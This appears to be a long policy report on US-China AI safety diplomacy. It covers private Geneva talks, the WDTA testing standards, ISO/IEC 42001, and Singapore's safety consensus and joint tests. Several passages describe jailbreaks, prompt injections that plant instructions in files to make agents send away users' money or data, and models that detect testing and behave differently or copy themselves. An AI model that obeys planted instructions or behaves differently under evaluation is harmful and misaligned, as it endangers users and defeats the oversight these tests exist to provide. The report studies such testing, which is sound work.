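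None of the press accounts names the funders of the Shaikh Group's meetings, but other organisers have been more open. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) credits the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation with funding its talks with Tsinghua. *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises wealthy donors, lists grants the charity made or advised on, including $100,000 for the Brookings talks and €115,000 for a US-China session on AI and biological risks. A single donor can evidently fund a large part of such a dialogue, and so may influence its agenda. There is no sign that anyone steered the Shaikh Group's meetings to serve their own interests, but outsiders cannot check.

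### What came of them

Participants told the Financial Times that the talks had influenced discussion around a UN Security Council meeting on AI in July 2023 and Britain's AI summit that November. The first claim is plausible. On 18 July the Council heard from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. But the first Geneva meeting was in the same month, which left little time for it to change anyone's speech. At the British summit, the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged possible catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control. Many diplomats and scientists had worked on that text, so a private meeting in October deserves only a small share of the credit.

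One negotiator expected more meetings, with proposals for making AI systems fit each society's laws and values. It is unclear whether those meetings took place. The Shaikh Group's meetings have produced no public joint statement, research agenda or test method.

Unlike the Geneva talks, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced public consensus statements. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. One, agreed in Beijing, set "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, such as copying themselves without human approval or deceiving regulators. Other people can quote that text, criticise it or build a test from it. Secrecy probably made it easier for company staff to attend the Geneva talks, but it left nothing for anyone else to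 use.

The US and Chinese governments held their own AI meeting in Geneva in May 2024. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) traces that meeting to a commitment by Biden and Xi in November 2023 and months of official preparation, not to the private talks. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the American side brought technical experts, but the meeting made no meaningful progress. That weakens the idea that such talks fail simply because the participants lack technical expertise.

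Unofficial talks have multiplied since. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* cites a count by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, of 12 such dialogues between China and the West. In June 2026 a Tsinghua delegation spent five days in Geneva for unofficial dialogues and UN consultations on military AI (CISS, 2026). A Brookings podcast recorded there shortly afterwards attributed the survival of the seven-year-old Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue to mutual interest, not mutual trust (*From Geneva*, 2026).

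Geneva-based mediators have also organised talks, though not always in Geneva. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue held four meetings with Tsinghua's centre (CISS) in 2024 and 2025, but these were for Chinese and European experts. CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises them. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy brought Americans and Chinese together in Vienna in December 2025 to discuss AI and nuclear energy, and issued a chair's summary (GCSP's *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy*, 2026).

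These are mainly meetings of academics and former officials. Unusually, staff from leading developers took part in 2023, and that would be harder to repeat. The US government put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, which limits what an American engineer could tell its researchers in private. Since the distillation charges, an American developer would also have to justify letting its safety staff meet privately with the accused companies.

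### Security tests with famous names attached

On 16 April 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy (WDTA) released two AI standards at a side event of the annual meeting of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development. One is for testing applications built on generative AI, and the other is for testing language models themselves. Researchers from Nvidia and elsewhere wrote the first, and employees of Ant, the Chinese payments company affiliated with Alibaba, wrote the second, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's Ant, Baidu, Tencent collaborate with US firms OpenAI, Nvidia*.

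Press reports gave the American companies a larger role than Ant had. Ant's engineering blog said that "experts from" OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had compiled the standards (AntTech, *WDTA Releases International Standards for Generative AI and Large Language Model*). The South China Morning Post described the companies as working together to publish them. TechNode's *Ant, Baidu and Tencent partner with US AI firms* (2024) misidentified the publisher as the United Nations and gave the wrong title for one of the two standards.

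Ant's wording is the most modest and most credible. The standards list individual contributors with their employers' names. Such a credit may reflect months of drafting or a page of comments, and it doesn't show that anyone senior at OpenAI approved the result. A company that endorses a standard usually announces it or reports results under it, and none of the American companies appears to have done either.

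The UN connection is also weak. WDTA's *Large Language Model Security Testing Method* (2024) is labelled a "WDTA norm" and the academy's property in its own text. A side event at a UN meeting requires a room and a slot in the programme but no vote by member states. Peter Major chaired the UN commission and was also the academy's honorary chairman, according to a photograph caption in Chen and Feng's *New AI supply chain standard brings together Ant, Tencent, Baidu*. His dual role probably helped the academy get its slot, and it contributed to reporters' misunderstanding of what had happened there.

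The language-model standard measures how well a model withstands people who try to make it misbehave. A tester sends it hostile prompts, some of which try to override its instructions while others disguise a forbidden request. The standard grades attacks by how much the attacker knows, from random attempts to attacks by someone who can inspect the model's internals. The tester then calculates two main figures:

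- The attack success rate is the share of attacks that get the model to do what the attacker wanted.
- The decline rate is the share that the model refuses to answer. The two need not add up to 100 per cent, because a model may also give a harmless or confused answer.

WDTA's *Generative AI Application Security Testing and Validation Standard* (2024) covers the software around the model. Someone building a customer-service assistant would check the choice of model, the database the assistant retrieves documents from, how it handles prompts and answers, and any actions it can take by itself.

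These are sensible checks, and publishing them reveals little because security researchers already know the main types of attack. But they leave out much of what worries the two governments. They measure how well a model resists hostile prompts, but not what it can do once someone has removed its safeguards. A model could score well and still be able to plan a serious cyberattack for the people who control it, or behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

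The clearest example of a company using the language-model standard is AlipayHK, a Hong Kong payment app linked to Ant. In March 2025, at a WDTA forum in Hong Kong, it became one of the first companies to receive a certificate under the standard, according to Ant International (2025). Ant employees had written the test it passed. AlipayHK may fully deserve the certificate, but an American regulator would have little reason to rely on it without an independent laboratory's results.

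Ant has also been involved in the academy's later work. In September 2024 WDTA released a third standard, on the security of language models' supply chains, at a technology conference in Shanghai that Ant had helped to establish. The Greater China arm of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, worked on it with Ant and with people from Microsoft, Google and Meta, according to AntTech's *WDTA Releases First International Standard for Large‑Model Supply‑Chain Security*. A further standard covers AI agents, and AntTech's *What Is the New AI Agent Safety Testing Standard* reports early assessments in finance and healthcare without giving results. It is unclear who funds the academy. All this suggests that one Chinese company has much more influence in the academy than any American one, but it is weaker evidence of deliberate capture, since Ant may simply have been the member most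 willing to do the work.

American export controls did not prevent the project, even though one of the Chinese participants, the speech-recognition company iFlytek, had been on the Entity List since 2019. The authors meant to publish their work, and American rules already exempted much standards work with listed companies.

### The committee where countries vote

ISO and IEC's joint committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, is much better established. Its parent committee approved its creation in Vladivostok in 2017, and it first met in Beijing from 18 to 20 April 2018, according to its *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024). ISO and IEC are both based in Geneva, but the committee's meetings move between countries and most are held elsewhere.

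The committee's members are national standards bodies, not companies. Each has one vote, and a draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes cast are against it. An early list of voting members had 22 countries, including China and the United States. If all 22 voted, six votes against would stop a draft. Neither China nor the United States could block a draft alone or pass one without support from many other members.

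An engineer's idea passes through several groups before it becomes part of a standard. In the United States, companies and other organisations agree on positions in a national committee under ANSI. China has a matching committee, whose secretariat is at the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a state body. SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standards, reported that more than 400 people from government, industry and universities attended that committee's standards week in December 2025. Experts then write the international drafts in working groups, and countries comment and vote on them. A finished standard therefore carries no company's endorsement, although company employees wrote much of it.

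Americans have held the main offices. ANSI runs the secretariat, and Wael Diab, whom the committee lists as an American, has chaired it from the start and will do so until the end of 2027, according to ISO. Diab worked for Huawei when the committee began. Officeholders' nationalities are therefore an uncertain measure of national influence, since having an American chairman with a Chinese employer could reassure both sides or alarm either of them.

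Some Americans still expect China to steer international standards bodies. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) calls this suspicion the main obstacle to writing frontier AI safety standards with China. It suggests that the American AI safety institute work directly with a Chinese equivalent in a smaller forum. SC 42's own record shows little open conflict. Its plenary at Versailles in October 2024 produced 34 numbered resolutions, which delegates passed unanimously unless the minutes said otherwise (*Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024). Unanimity may mean that members really agreed, or that they had already dropped whatever they could not agree on.

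The work has also continued through bad periods in the two countries' relations. The parent committee met in Chengdu from 10 to 14 November 2025, with American and Chinese delegates among more than 100 participants. On the first day, the United States suspended its rule on companies owned by listed companies. According to SESEC, China sent 29 experts and secured a new group on computing systems modelled on the brain, with a Chinese convenor. Modest gains like this encourage a country to keep sending people.

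### What standard 42001 covers

The committee's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation controls its development or use of AI. Such a system resembles the safety management systems that American experts taught to Chinese airlines.

Managers first decide which of their AI activities the system covers and who is responsible for them. They assess the risks, including possible effects on individuals and society, and choose measures to reduce them. An annex lists 38 such measures, and the organisation must justify leaving any out. It then monitors the results, audits itself and corrects what went wrong. An outside auditor can certify that it has done all this. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, and Chinese cloud companies hold certificates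 too, so companies in both countries have a common way to describe how they manage AI.

A hospital that buys software to read X-rays can earn the same certificate as a company training one of the world's most capable models. The standard requires a developer to have a process for making decisions about safety and security, but leaves the decisions to the developer. It does not specify how good at hacking a model must be before its developer should withhold it, which tests for dangerous abilities to run, or how to protect a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft. An auditor could find every document in order at a company that had set its limits far too high.

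There are good reasons for this gap. Most of the voting countries have no company that trains such models, and they want rules that their own banks and hospitals can use. International standards usually take about three years to write, so a detailed test would be out of date by the time it was published. Anyone can buy the standards, so they cannot contain the answers to a weapons test. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* likewise suggests that its smaller US-China forum might be especially useful for process and management standards.

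The two countries' documents suggest that common ground exists at this general level. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese government and company texts and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on the need to tell users how AI systems work. However, they collected the texts in April 2024, before Trump returned to office, and countries that agree reliability matters may still disagree about which models are unreliable.

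### Switzerland's turn as summit host

Switzerland will host the next international AI summit at Geneva's Palexpo centre on 21 and 22 June 2027. It will be the fifth in the series that began in Britain in 2023, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist and former head of the CERN laboratory, in charge of preparations. The summit's two broad priorities are using AI to spread prosperity and encouraging its safe and responsible use.

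The Swiss government estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs and says that sponsors will not influence the agenda or the political outcome. That promise is useful because outsiders know little about how the Shaikh Group's meetings and WDTA are funded. But the money is for an event, and Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit* (2026) called the budget rather small, though the responsible minister was confident of success.

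A lack of American interest may be a bigger problem than money. Geneva hosted the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI governance in July 2026. At a UN conference that month, Chinese officials and executives met ministers from Pakistan, Russia, Zambia and elsewhere to promote Chinese open-source AI, while the United States was withdrawing from many international bodies (Semafor, *Token diplomacy*). Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the same pattern. Switzerland's president calls Geneva "the epicentre of multilateralism", but that has little appeal for a US administration that distrusts global governance.

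The official channel has also moved from Geneva to New York, Washington and Shenzhen, and China called the new dialogue an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). If that dialogue breaks down, an already scheduled summit would give US and Chinese officials and developers a reason to be in the same city.

A summit alone would not make Geneva a place for testing models. Switzerland was not a founding member of the international network of government AI safety institutes in November 2024, and neutrality has not guaranteed it a supply of the necessary chips. In January 2025, a Biden administration rule left it off a list of 18 close partners with largely unrestricted access to advanced AI chips. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply with it, but a Swiss laboratory that tested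 Chinese models on American chips would still depend on the US government's consent.

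## Singapore as host of AI safety meetings and tests

The private talks in Geneva in 2023 brought American developers together mostly with Chinese scholars. Singapore has since come closer to bringing together developers from both countries. In May 2026, employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant helped revise a list of AI safety research priorities there, alongside employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Singapore also leads joint tests of AI models, which is harder than hosting meetings, but with a different group of countries that does not include China.

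Singapore is easy for Americans and Chinese to visit. Neither need a visa for a short trip, English and Mandarin are both widely spoken, and large technology companies from both countries have offices there. An engineer can attend a workshop during an ordinary business trip, which is easier to explain to a suspicious employer than a flight to the rival's capital.

### What Singapore gains from hosting

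Singapore will not build the leading models, but its government already depends on them. More than 1,500 officers at its technology agency use Anthropic's coding tool, according to *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore on AI safety* (Koh, 2026). The national language model, Sea-Lion, has been based on Alibaba's Qwen since an October 2025 update, according to The Nation's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research*.

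In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, the digital minister named this dependence as one of her government's main worries (Teo, 2026). If such a system fails, officials may not be able to see how it works or how its makers decided who could use it. She also said that Singapore could not outspend the biggest spenders on AI, so it would compete by offering an environment of trust. Tan Kiat How, a minister in the same department, has compared this to Singapore's rise as a financial centre. The domestic market was small, but companies and investors from many countries felt confident operating there.

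Singapore has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with both rivals, and that reason will probably last longer than goodwill would. It also has a reason to make its meetings look successful. The American physicist Max Tegmark, who helped organise the first meeting, told Euronews (2025) that the Paris AI summit of February 2025 had wrongly suggested that people disagree about AI safety, and that Singapore "was clever to say yes, there is an agreement".

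### The 2025 consensus

That agreement is the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. A committee of eight academics wrote the first draft, drawing on the International AI Safety Report (a scientific review backed by 33 governments) and on priority lists from OpenAI, Anthropic, the US standards agency NIST and others. Three of the eight worked at American universities and two at Tsinghua. The committee sent the draft to everyone invited to a meeting in Singapore on 26 April 2025, where more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it. After several rounds of changes, Singapore published the result on 8 May.

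The contributors on the American side came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The Chinese contributors came from Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and publicly backed laboratories in Shanghai and Beijing, but not from Alibaba or any other big Chinese developer. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) states that contributors spoke only for themselves. No company or government committed itself to anything, so Euronews overstated the contributors' role when it described company "representatives" and "leaders from 11 countries".

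The research priorities fall into three areas:

- **Risk assessment** means finding out how likely and how severe a harm is. It covers tests of dangerous abilities, forecasts of effects on society, and secure facilities where outsiders can examine a model without being able to steal it.
- **Development** means building a system that behaves as intended. Researchers have to specify the behaviour they want, design a system to produce it, and verify that it does.
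- **Control** means watching a system after its release and stepping in when it misbehaves. It also includes tracking AI use more widely and preparing society for failures.

The areas overlap. For example, a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons can count as part of a system's design or as a control placed around it.

The committee left out research on AI policy, and this made agreement easier. Yang's *Transnational AI Ethics and Singapore's Position in International Ethical Fragmentation* argues that technical safety is hard to separate from politics, because people's values affect what they count as a risk. For instance, Chinese rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a Chinese regulator would consider some criticism unsafe that an American developer would defend. The objection matters less for the gravest dangers. For example, neither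 government wants a model to help a stranger make a pathogen.

### Why a rival might share safety research

Song and colleagues argue that some safety research is an "area of mutual interest", which developers would benefit from sharing even with competitors. Their examples include risk thresholds, some ways of verifying what a developer has done, standards for managing risk, and some evaluations. They argue that some safety advances give their owner hardly any competitive edge, so developers lose little by sharing them. Every developer also gains when the others are careful, because an accident or an attack hurts people far from where the model was built and may turn the public against the whole technology. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but collaborate on safety information and standards.

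The argument comes from academic work on where geopolitical rivals could cooperate. The work's lead writer, Ben Bucknall of Oxford, later contributed to the second edition, so that edition's support for the argument is not independent.

The argument is stronger for some kinds of research than for others. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes it harder for anyone to build a pathogen, and a company that does it well loses nothing if a rival copies the method. The same goes for filters that remove child abuse images from training data. Tests of hacking ability are much harder to share, which is why the US government classifies its own benchmark.

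AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, raise a further problem. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) say in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that worries about reliability and security are among the main things holding back the adoption of agents. If that is right, a company that stops its agents from obeying instructions hidden in a web page has something valuable to sell and a good reason to keep the method to itself. The claim that companies lose little competitive advantage by sharing would then be wrong for some of the research that customers want most.

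### What followed the list

When the scientists met again a year later, Teo said she was encouraged by "offers of funding" for projects prioritised through the Consensus, and hoped they would move the work from dialogue to action. She named no donor, sum or project. There is no public sign that an American and a Chinese laboratory have started a joint project because of the Consensus.

Britain moved faster with a narrower group. Its AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million for alignment research. Later backers raised the pool to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the project has announced its first 60 grants. The institute's list of partners includes Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, and Canadian and Australian government bodies, but no organization from China or Singapore.

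Some smaller projects involved China, though none clearly came from the Consensus:

- Singapore organised a regional challenge in which experts tried to make advanced models misbehave in local languages. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, by officials of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists China among the countries involved, with India, Japan, South Korea and several Southeast Asian states.
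- Alibaba has a joint research institute with Nanyang Technological University (NTU), which also houses Singapore's AI safety institute. The Alibaba partnership supported *SeaExam and SeaBench* (2025), a pair of tests of how well models handle questions from Southeast Asia. They measure ability more than safety.
- The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that backs the Singapore meetings, advertised PhD fellowships in US-China AI governance. These are separate from the Consensus and train people to study cooperation.

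### The second exchange, May 2026

The main conference of the second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety took place on the resort island of Sentosa on 18 and 19 May 2026. IMDA organised the event with support from the Future of Life Institute and the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, according to *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (Roy Choudhury, 2026). More than 100 people from 13 countries attended. China announced the official AI dialogue on the second day.

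The largest change from 2025 was among the Chinese contributors. Besides the universities and laboratories, the list now includes employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, and two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute under the industry ministry. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot do not appear. The five American companies mentioned earlier are all listed, as is the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers. No US government body is listed, so the US government apparently did not work on the text, although officials from Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea and India did.

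A Huawei engineer took part even though the company is on the Entity List. The engineer probably didn't need a licence because the participants, like those in open standards groups, were writing something for publication.

The steering committee was well balanced by country of institution, with five of its 14 members from organisations in China, four from the United States, three from Singapore and two from Canada. It was less balanced in outlook. Four members, Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell, had co-founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2023, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Seven people on the full list give an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which became widely known in 2023 for demanding a pause in the training of the most powerful models. Bengio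 and colleagues report a high level of agreement on priorities, and some of it surely reflects who accepted the invitation. The agreement is still useful to know about, but it is weaker evidence of what Alibaba's or Meta's management would agree to.

The meeting produced two texts, dated July 2026. The main report updates the research priorities and adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone was not enough. It also reflects how much harder testing had become in a year. Some models can now detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research, a British evaluator, could not draw reliable conclusions about one Anthropic model's behaviour because its output so often included remarks that it was probably in a test. According to the report, openly downloadable models are also only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones,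 so dangerous abilities spread quickly to people no developer can supervise.

The report lists shared infrastructure for reporting AI incidents as an area of mutual interest. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the way aircraft makers pool accident data. They do not propose who should run it or what companies would have to report, and the meeting did not set it up.

The second text sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access its task requires and making sure that people can interrupt it. For each principle, it describes rules, drafts or guidance from jurisdictions including the United States, China, Singapore and the EU, followed by developers' technical practices. Developers in China and the United States can use it to check whether they mean the same thing by "human oversight". The text draws on developers' documents and published research, and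 describes its findings as exploratory because practice is still changing. The principles are not binding, but they are closer to common rules than anything the Geneva talks produced.

Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that a lack of research may not be the main obstacle to managing the risks. Companies need stronger reasons to use what researchers already know, and another meeting of scientists cannot provide them.

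### Joint tests of AI models

Singapore does its testing work through the international network of government AI safety institutes, and has co-led the network's testing. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Britain became coordinator, and the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

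**China is not a member of the network and took part in none of its three published joint tests.** The United States led the first, a pilot, with Britain and Singapore, but did not take part in the second or third.

The second test asked whether models are as safe in other languages as in English. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe how it worked:

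1. Singapore's institute assembled 699 English prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, along with "jailbreaks", which try to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.
2. The partners translated them into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, or checked machine translations. This produced more than 6,000 new prompts.
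3. Singapore ran the prompts through two openly downloadable models, Mistral Large from France and Google's Gemma 2, using its own open-source testing software, Moonshot.
4. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable. People who knew the language then judged the answers too, and their verdict took precedence.

Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English, but the results in every language were within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. Both models' safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks and strongest against requests to violate intellectual property. In several languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese, the models sometimes warned the user but still gave part of the harmful instructions. The automated judge was useful for a first pass but missed subtle cases.

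The third test covered AI agents. Britain led the part on hacking, and Singapore led the nine-language part on fraud and leaks of private information. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each language and simulated tools to carry them out. Some tasks were openly criminal. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a planted instruction to send the user's money or private data to someone else.

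One model behaved acceptably in 46 per cent of tasks on average and the other in 23 per cent. In the earlier test of conversation, the best categories had reached about 99 per cent. The low figures for agents exaggerate the danger somewhat, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or, in some cases, if it could not work the tools. About 30 per cent of the innocent tasks in English went wrong through poor execution. Each result comes from a single run. The two judge models disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the judge and the language, which is more worrying for anyone who wants to automate such tests. The judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than the humans.

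In the second test, Australia reran the Mandarin prompts and Canada wrote the analysis of the Cantonese ones. A Chinese institute could have helped. Chinese-speaking reviewers live in many countries, so the work got done without one, but most languages had only a few reviewers, and nobody in the exercise could compare the results with what Chinese regulators test for.

Joining might not satisfy Beijing, though, because the institutes that lead a test have most of the control. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, went through the public record of all three exercises and found that the leaders ran the models and built the tools for analysis each time. Kenya wrote new tasks about phishing and impersonation for the agent test, but there is no record of it running a model. Neither is there for Canada, so this is not just a matter of national wealth. (The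 reports may leave out some of what the other members did.)

A rival would be unlikely to accept results on those terms. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the test. A US-China exercise could do this with openly downloadable models, since each side could run the same prompts on the same models in its own country and compare answers. Singapore would then only have to maintain the prompts and settle how to score the answers. This would not work for the most capable closed models, because their developers would still have to give someone access.

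China can also read what the network publishes. The members finished their first guide to good testing practice in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, and the Singapore institute hosts the guide, NAAIMES (2026), on its website. But the members do not plan to publish everything. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a companion essay in which Canada's institute argues for being open about aims and methods but withholding sensitive details, such as test questions about weapons or hacking and new ways to bypass safeguards. A Chinese tester could not easily reconstruct those details.

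### AI Verify

Singapore also pursues testing through companies. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, develops open-source tools for checking AI systems. The original AI Verify software, which the government opened to everyone in June 2023, tests conventional models for qualities such as fairness and robustness. Moonshot, the later program used in the joint exercises, tests language models.

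When the foundation started, its premier members, who help to set its direction, were Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce, the Singaporean company Aicadium and IMDA itself. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company on the Entity List, was one of more than 60 general members. So American companies had more say than Chinese ones, but anyone in China can download, change and use the tools without joining.

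The foundation's recent work is mostly about ordinary business uses. Roy Choudhury reports that its testing programme has examined 30 applications from 14 sectors since February 2025. In May 2026 the foundation announced a scheme to accredit private testing companies, starting in the third quarter of the year, so that a hospital, for example, could choose a tester from an approved list. An accredited tester in Singapore might one day check an American and a Chinese product by the same method, which customers in both countries could find useful. The tester would still be examining finished products, with whatever access the customer has, and the foundation has not offered to examine a developer's unreleased model for the other country's benefit.

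### Singapore's proposals in September 2026

In late September 2026, while the United States and China were agreeing on their own channel for AI incidents, two Singaporean ministers made different proposals to different audiences.

Tan Kiat How spoke on 24 September at a forum organised by Business China, a non-profit that promotes ties between Singapore and China. *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026) reports his argument that countries can regulate AI differently and still agree on a few practical things. They need credible and more consistent ways to measure what a model can do, and agreement on when a dangerous ability should trigger extra safeguards. They should also report incidents and share information so that others can learn from serious failures, and keep communication channels open even when competition is intense. These steps fit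 easily with what the two rivals were already discussing and would not require a new institution.

Two days later the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further at the UN General Assembly. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, reports that he thought it too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry and the money involved. He said governments should instead explore all options, including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". In a framework convention, countries agree on principles and institutions first and negotiate detailed duties later. The 1992 UN climate convention followed this pattern, and its first binding emissions targets came five years later. Balakrishnan also suggested an international body for AI that could do some of what the UN agencies for telecommunications and nuclear energy do in their fields.

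He offered an idea to explore, not a draft treaty. But Singapore had just joined more than 20 countries and the EU in a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, that calls for binding international oversight of the most advanced models. The White House science adviser had something close to this in mind when he warned against a drift toward global governance. Singapore has a clear interest in international oversight, because a deal between Washington and Beijing alone would leave small countries with no say. But a mediator that campaigns for its own solution is in an awkward position if one of the parties has already rejected something like it.

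### An agreement with Anthropic but no Chinese counterpart

On 14 October 2026 Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding with Singapore's digital ministry and opened an office in the city. The company promised technical exchanges with the government on evaluating Anthropic's models for safety and security. Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, said that when the company trains a new model, "nobody really knows what exactly the capabilities are", so it helps to work with safety institutes.

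The agreement gives Singapore no priority access to unreleased models, Anthropic's regional policy head told reporters, though any organisation can apply to a programme for verified cybersecurity users. A senior Singaporean minister had called for developers to report AI-related cyber incidents promptly. In response, the policy head said Anthropic was committed to sharing information as quickly as it responsibly could.

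Singapore also has a financial stake in Anthropic. Koh notes that the country's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, first invested in September 2025 and led a $30 billion funding round in February 2026. The state is therefore an evaluator of Anthropic's models, a customer and a major investor. GIC and the safety institute are separate organisations, and nobody has shown that the investment affects any test. But a Chinese developer could fairly ask who would review a Singaporean report that ranked its model below Claude.

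No Chinese developer appears to have a matching agreement with Singapore on safety evaluation. Alibaba's links are a joint research institute and the use of Qwen in Sea-Lion, and neither obliges the company to discuss its safety test results. The nearest equivalent is a commercial project. Lee reports that Singapore's central bank is working with Mastercard, Visa and Ant International, a payments company with Chinese origins, on common ways to identify AI agents that make purchases. Knowing whose agent did what is one of the ten safety principles from the May exchange, so American and Chinese-linked companies are writing a small part of a common set of safety rules with a Singaporean agency because they want the payments to go through.

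The lack of a Chinese agreement matters less for testing than for responding to incidents. Many of the best Chinese models are free to download, so Singapore can test them after release without asking anyone. It gets no early access to them, but it gets none to Anthropic's models either. If a Chinese company's agents broke into a foreign network, however, Singapore would have no standing arrangement for asking the company's engineers what had happened.

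### Which jobs Singapore has done

| Job | Between the two rivals | With only one of them, or neither |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting meetings | Yes, in 2025 and 2026, though with no US government body among the listed contributors in 2026 | Not applicable |
| Passing messages | No public example | Anthropic's general promise to share information on cyber incidents |
| Writing common rules | In part: research priorities and principles for agents that bind nobody, and the payments work | Testing guide written by a network that includes the United States and not China |
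| Running or checking tests | No | Pilot with the United States and Britain; two later tests with neither rival |
| Settling disputes | No known case about AI safety | No known case about AI safety |

Singapore has an established arbitration centre that handles commercial cases from both countries, so it could probably take on the last job if a contract called for it. Testing between the rivals would need a larger change. Singapore has the staff, the software and some experience in Mandarin, but it has used them in a network that one rival has never belonged to. The other rival did not join the network's last two tests.

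## Singapore under American and Chinese pressure

Singapore can stay on good terms with both rivals and still have little control over the Chinese companies, American models and American chips on its territory, because American and Chinese laws still apply to them there. In 2026 Beijing reversed the sale of a Singapore company. Washington cut Singaporeans off from the strongest American models for almost three weeks, and later listed Singapore among the places from which chips were likely to be diverted to China. Each government also wanted Singapore in its own AI coalition.

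### Manus

Chinese founders started Manus, a company whose AI agents do research, coding and other tasks for paying users. In mid-2025 Manus and its parent company, Butterfly Effect, moved their headquarters to Singapore. Ang (2026) wrote in *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* that the two companies wanted to avoid scrutiny from Western regulators and to reach investors around the world. That December Manus agreed to a $2 billion sale to Meta. Beijing quickly moved to block the deal, and in April 2026 it ordered the companies to unwind it.

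Manus was a Singaporean company under Singaporean law, but Beijing claimed jurisdiction because the company still had a presence in China. Sebastian Wiendieck, a lawyer who heads Rödl's China practice, told the broadcaster CNA that regulators had "looked straight through the Singapore holding structure to the technology's Chinese origin". He expects the same treatment for any AI start-up with Chinese founders that tries to sell itself to an American buyer.

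Chinese law gives officials two main ways to look past a foreign address:

- Since January 2021, China's security review of foreign investment has covered indirect purchases as well as direct ones. A foreigner who buys a Singapore parent company also buys whatever it owns in China. If the reviewers object, they can order the buyer to dispose of the shares or assets and restore the earlier position.
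- A technique in China's export catalogue may need a licence before engineers in Beijing send it to Singapore, and moving the headquarters afterwards does not remove that requirement.

The order to unwind the sale looks like a use of the investment rules, since it matches the remedy they provide.

The United States also considers more than a company's local address. Quartz (2026) reported that in May the Commerce Department restated a 2023 rule requiring sellers of advanced chips to get a licence if the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in China, even if the chips are going elsewhere. A company like Manus might escape the American test by moving its headquarters, but it cannot change where its technology came from, which is what Beijing looked at.

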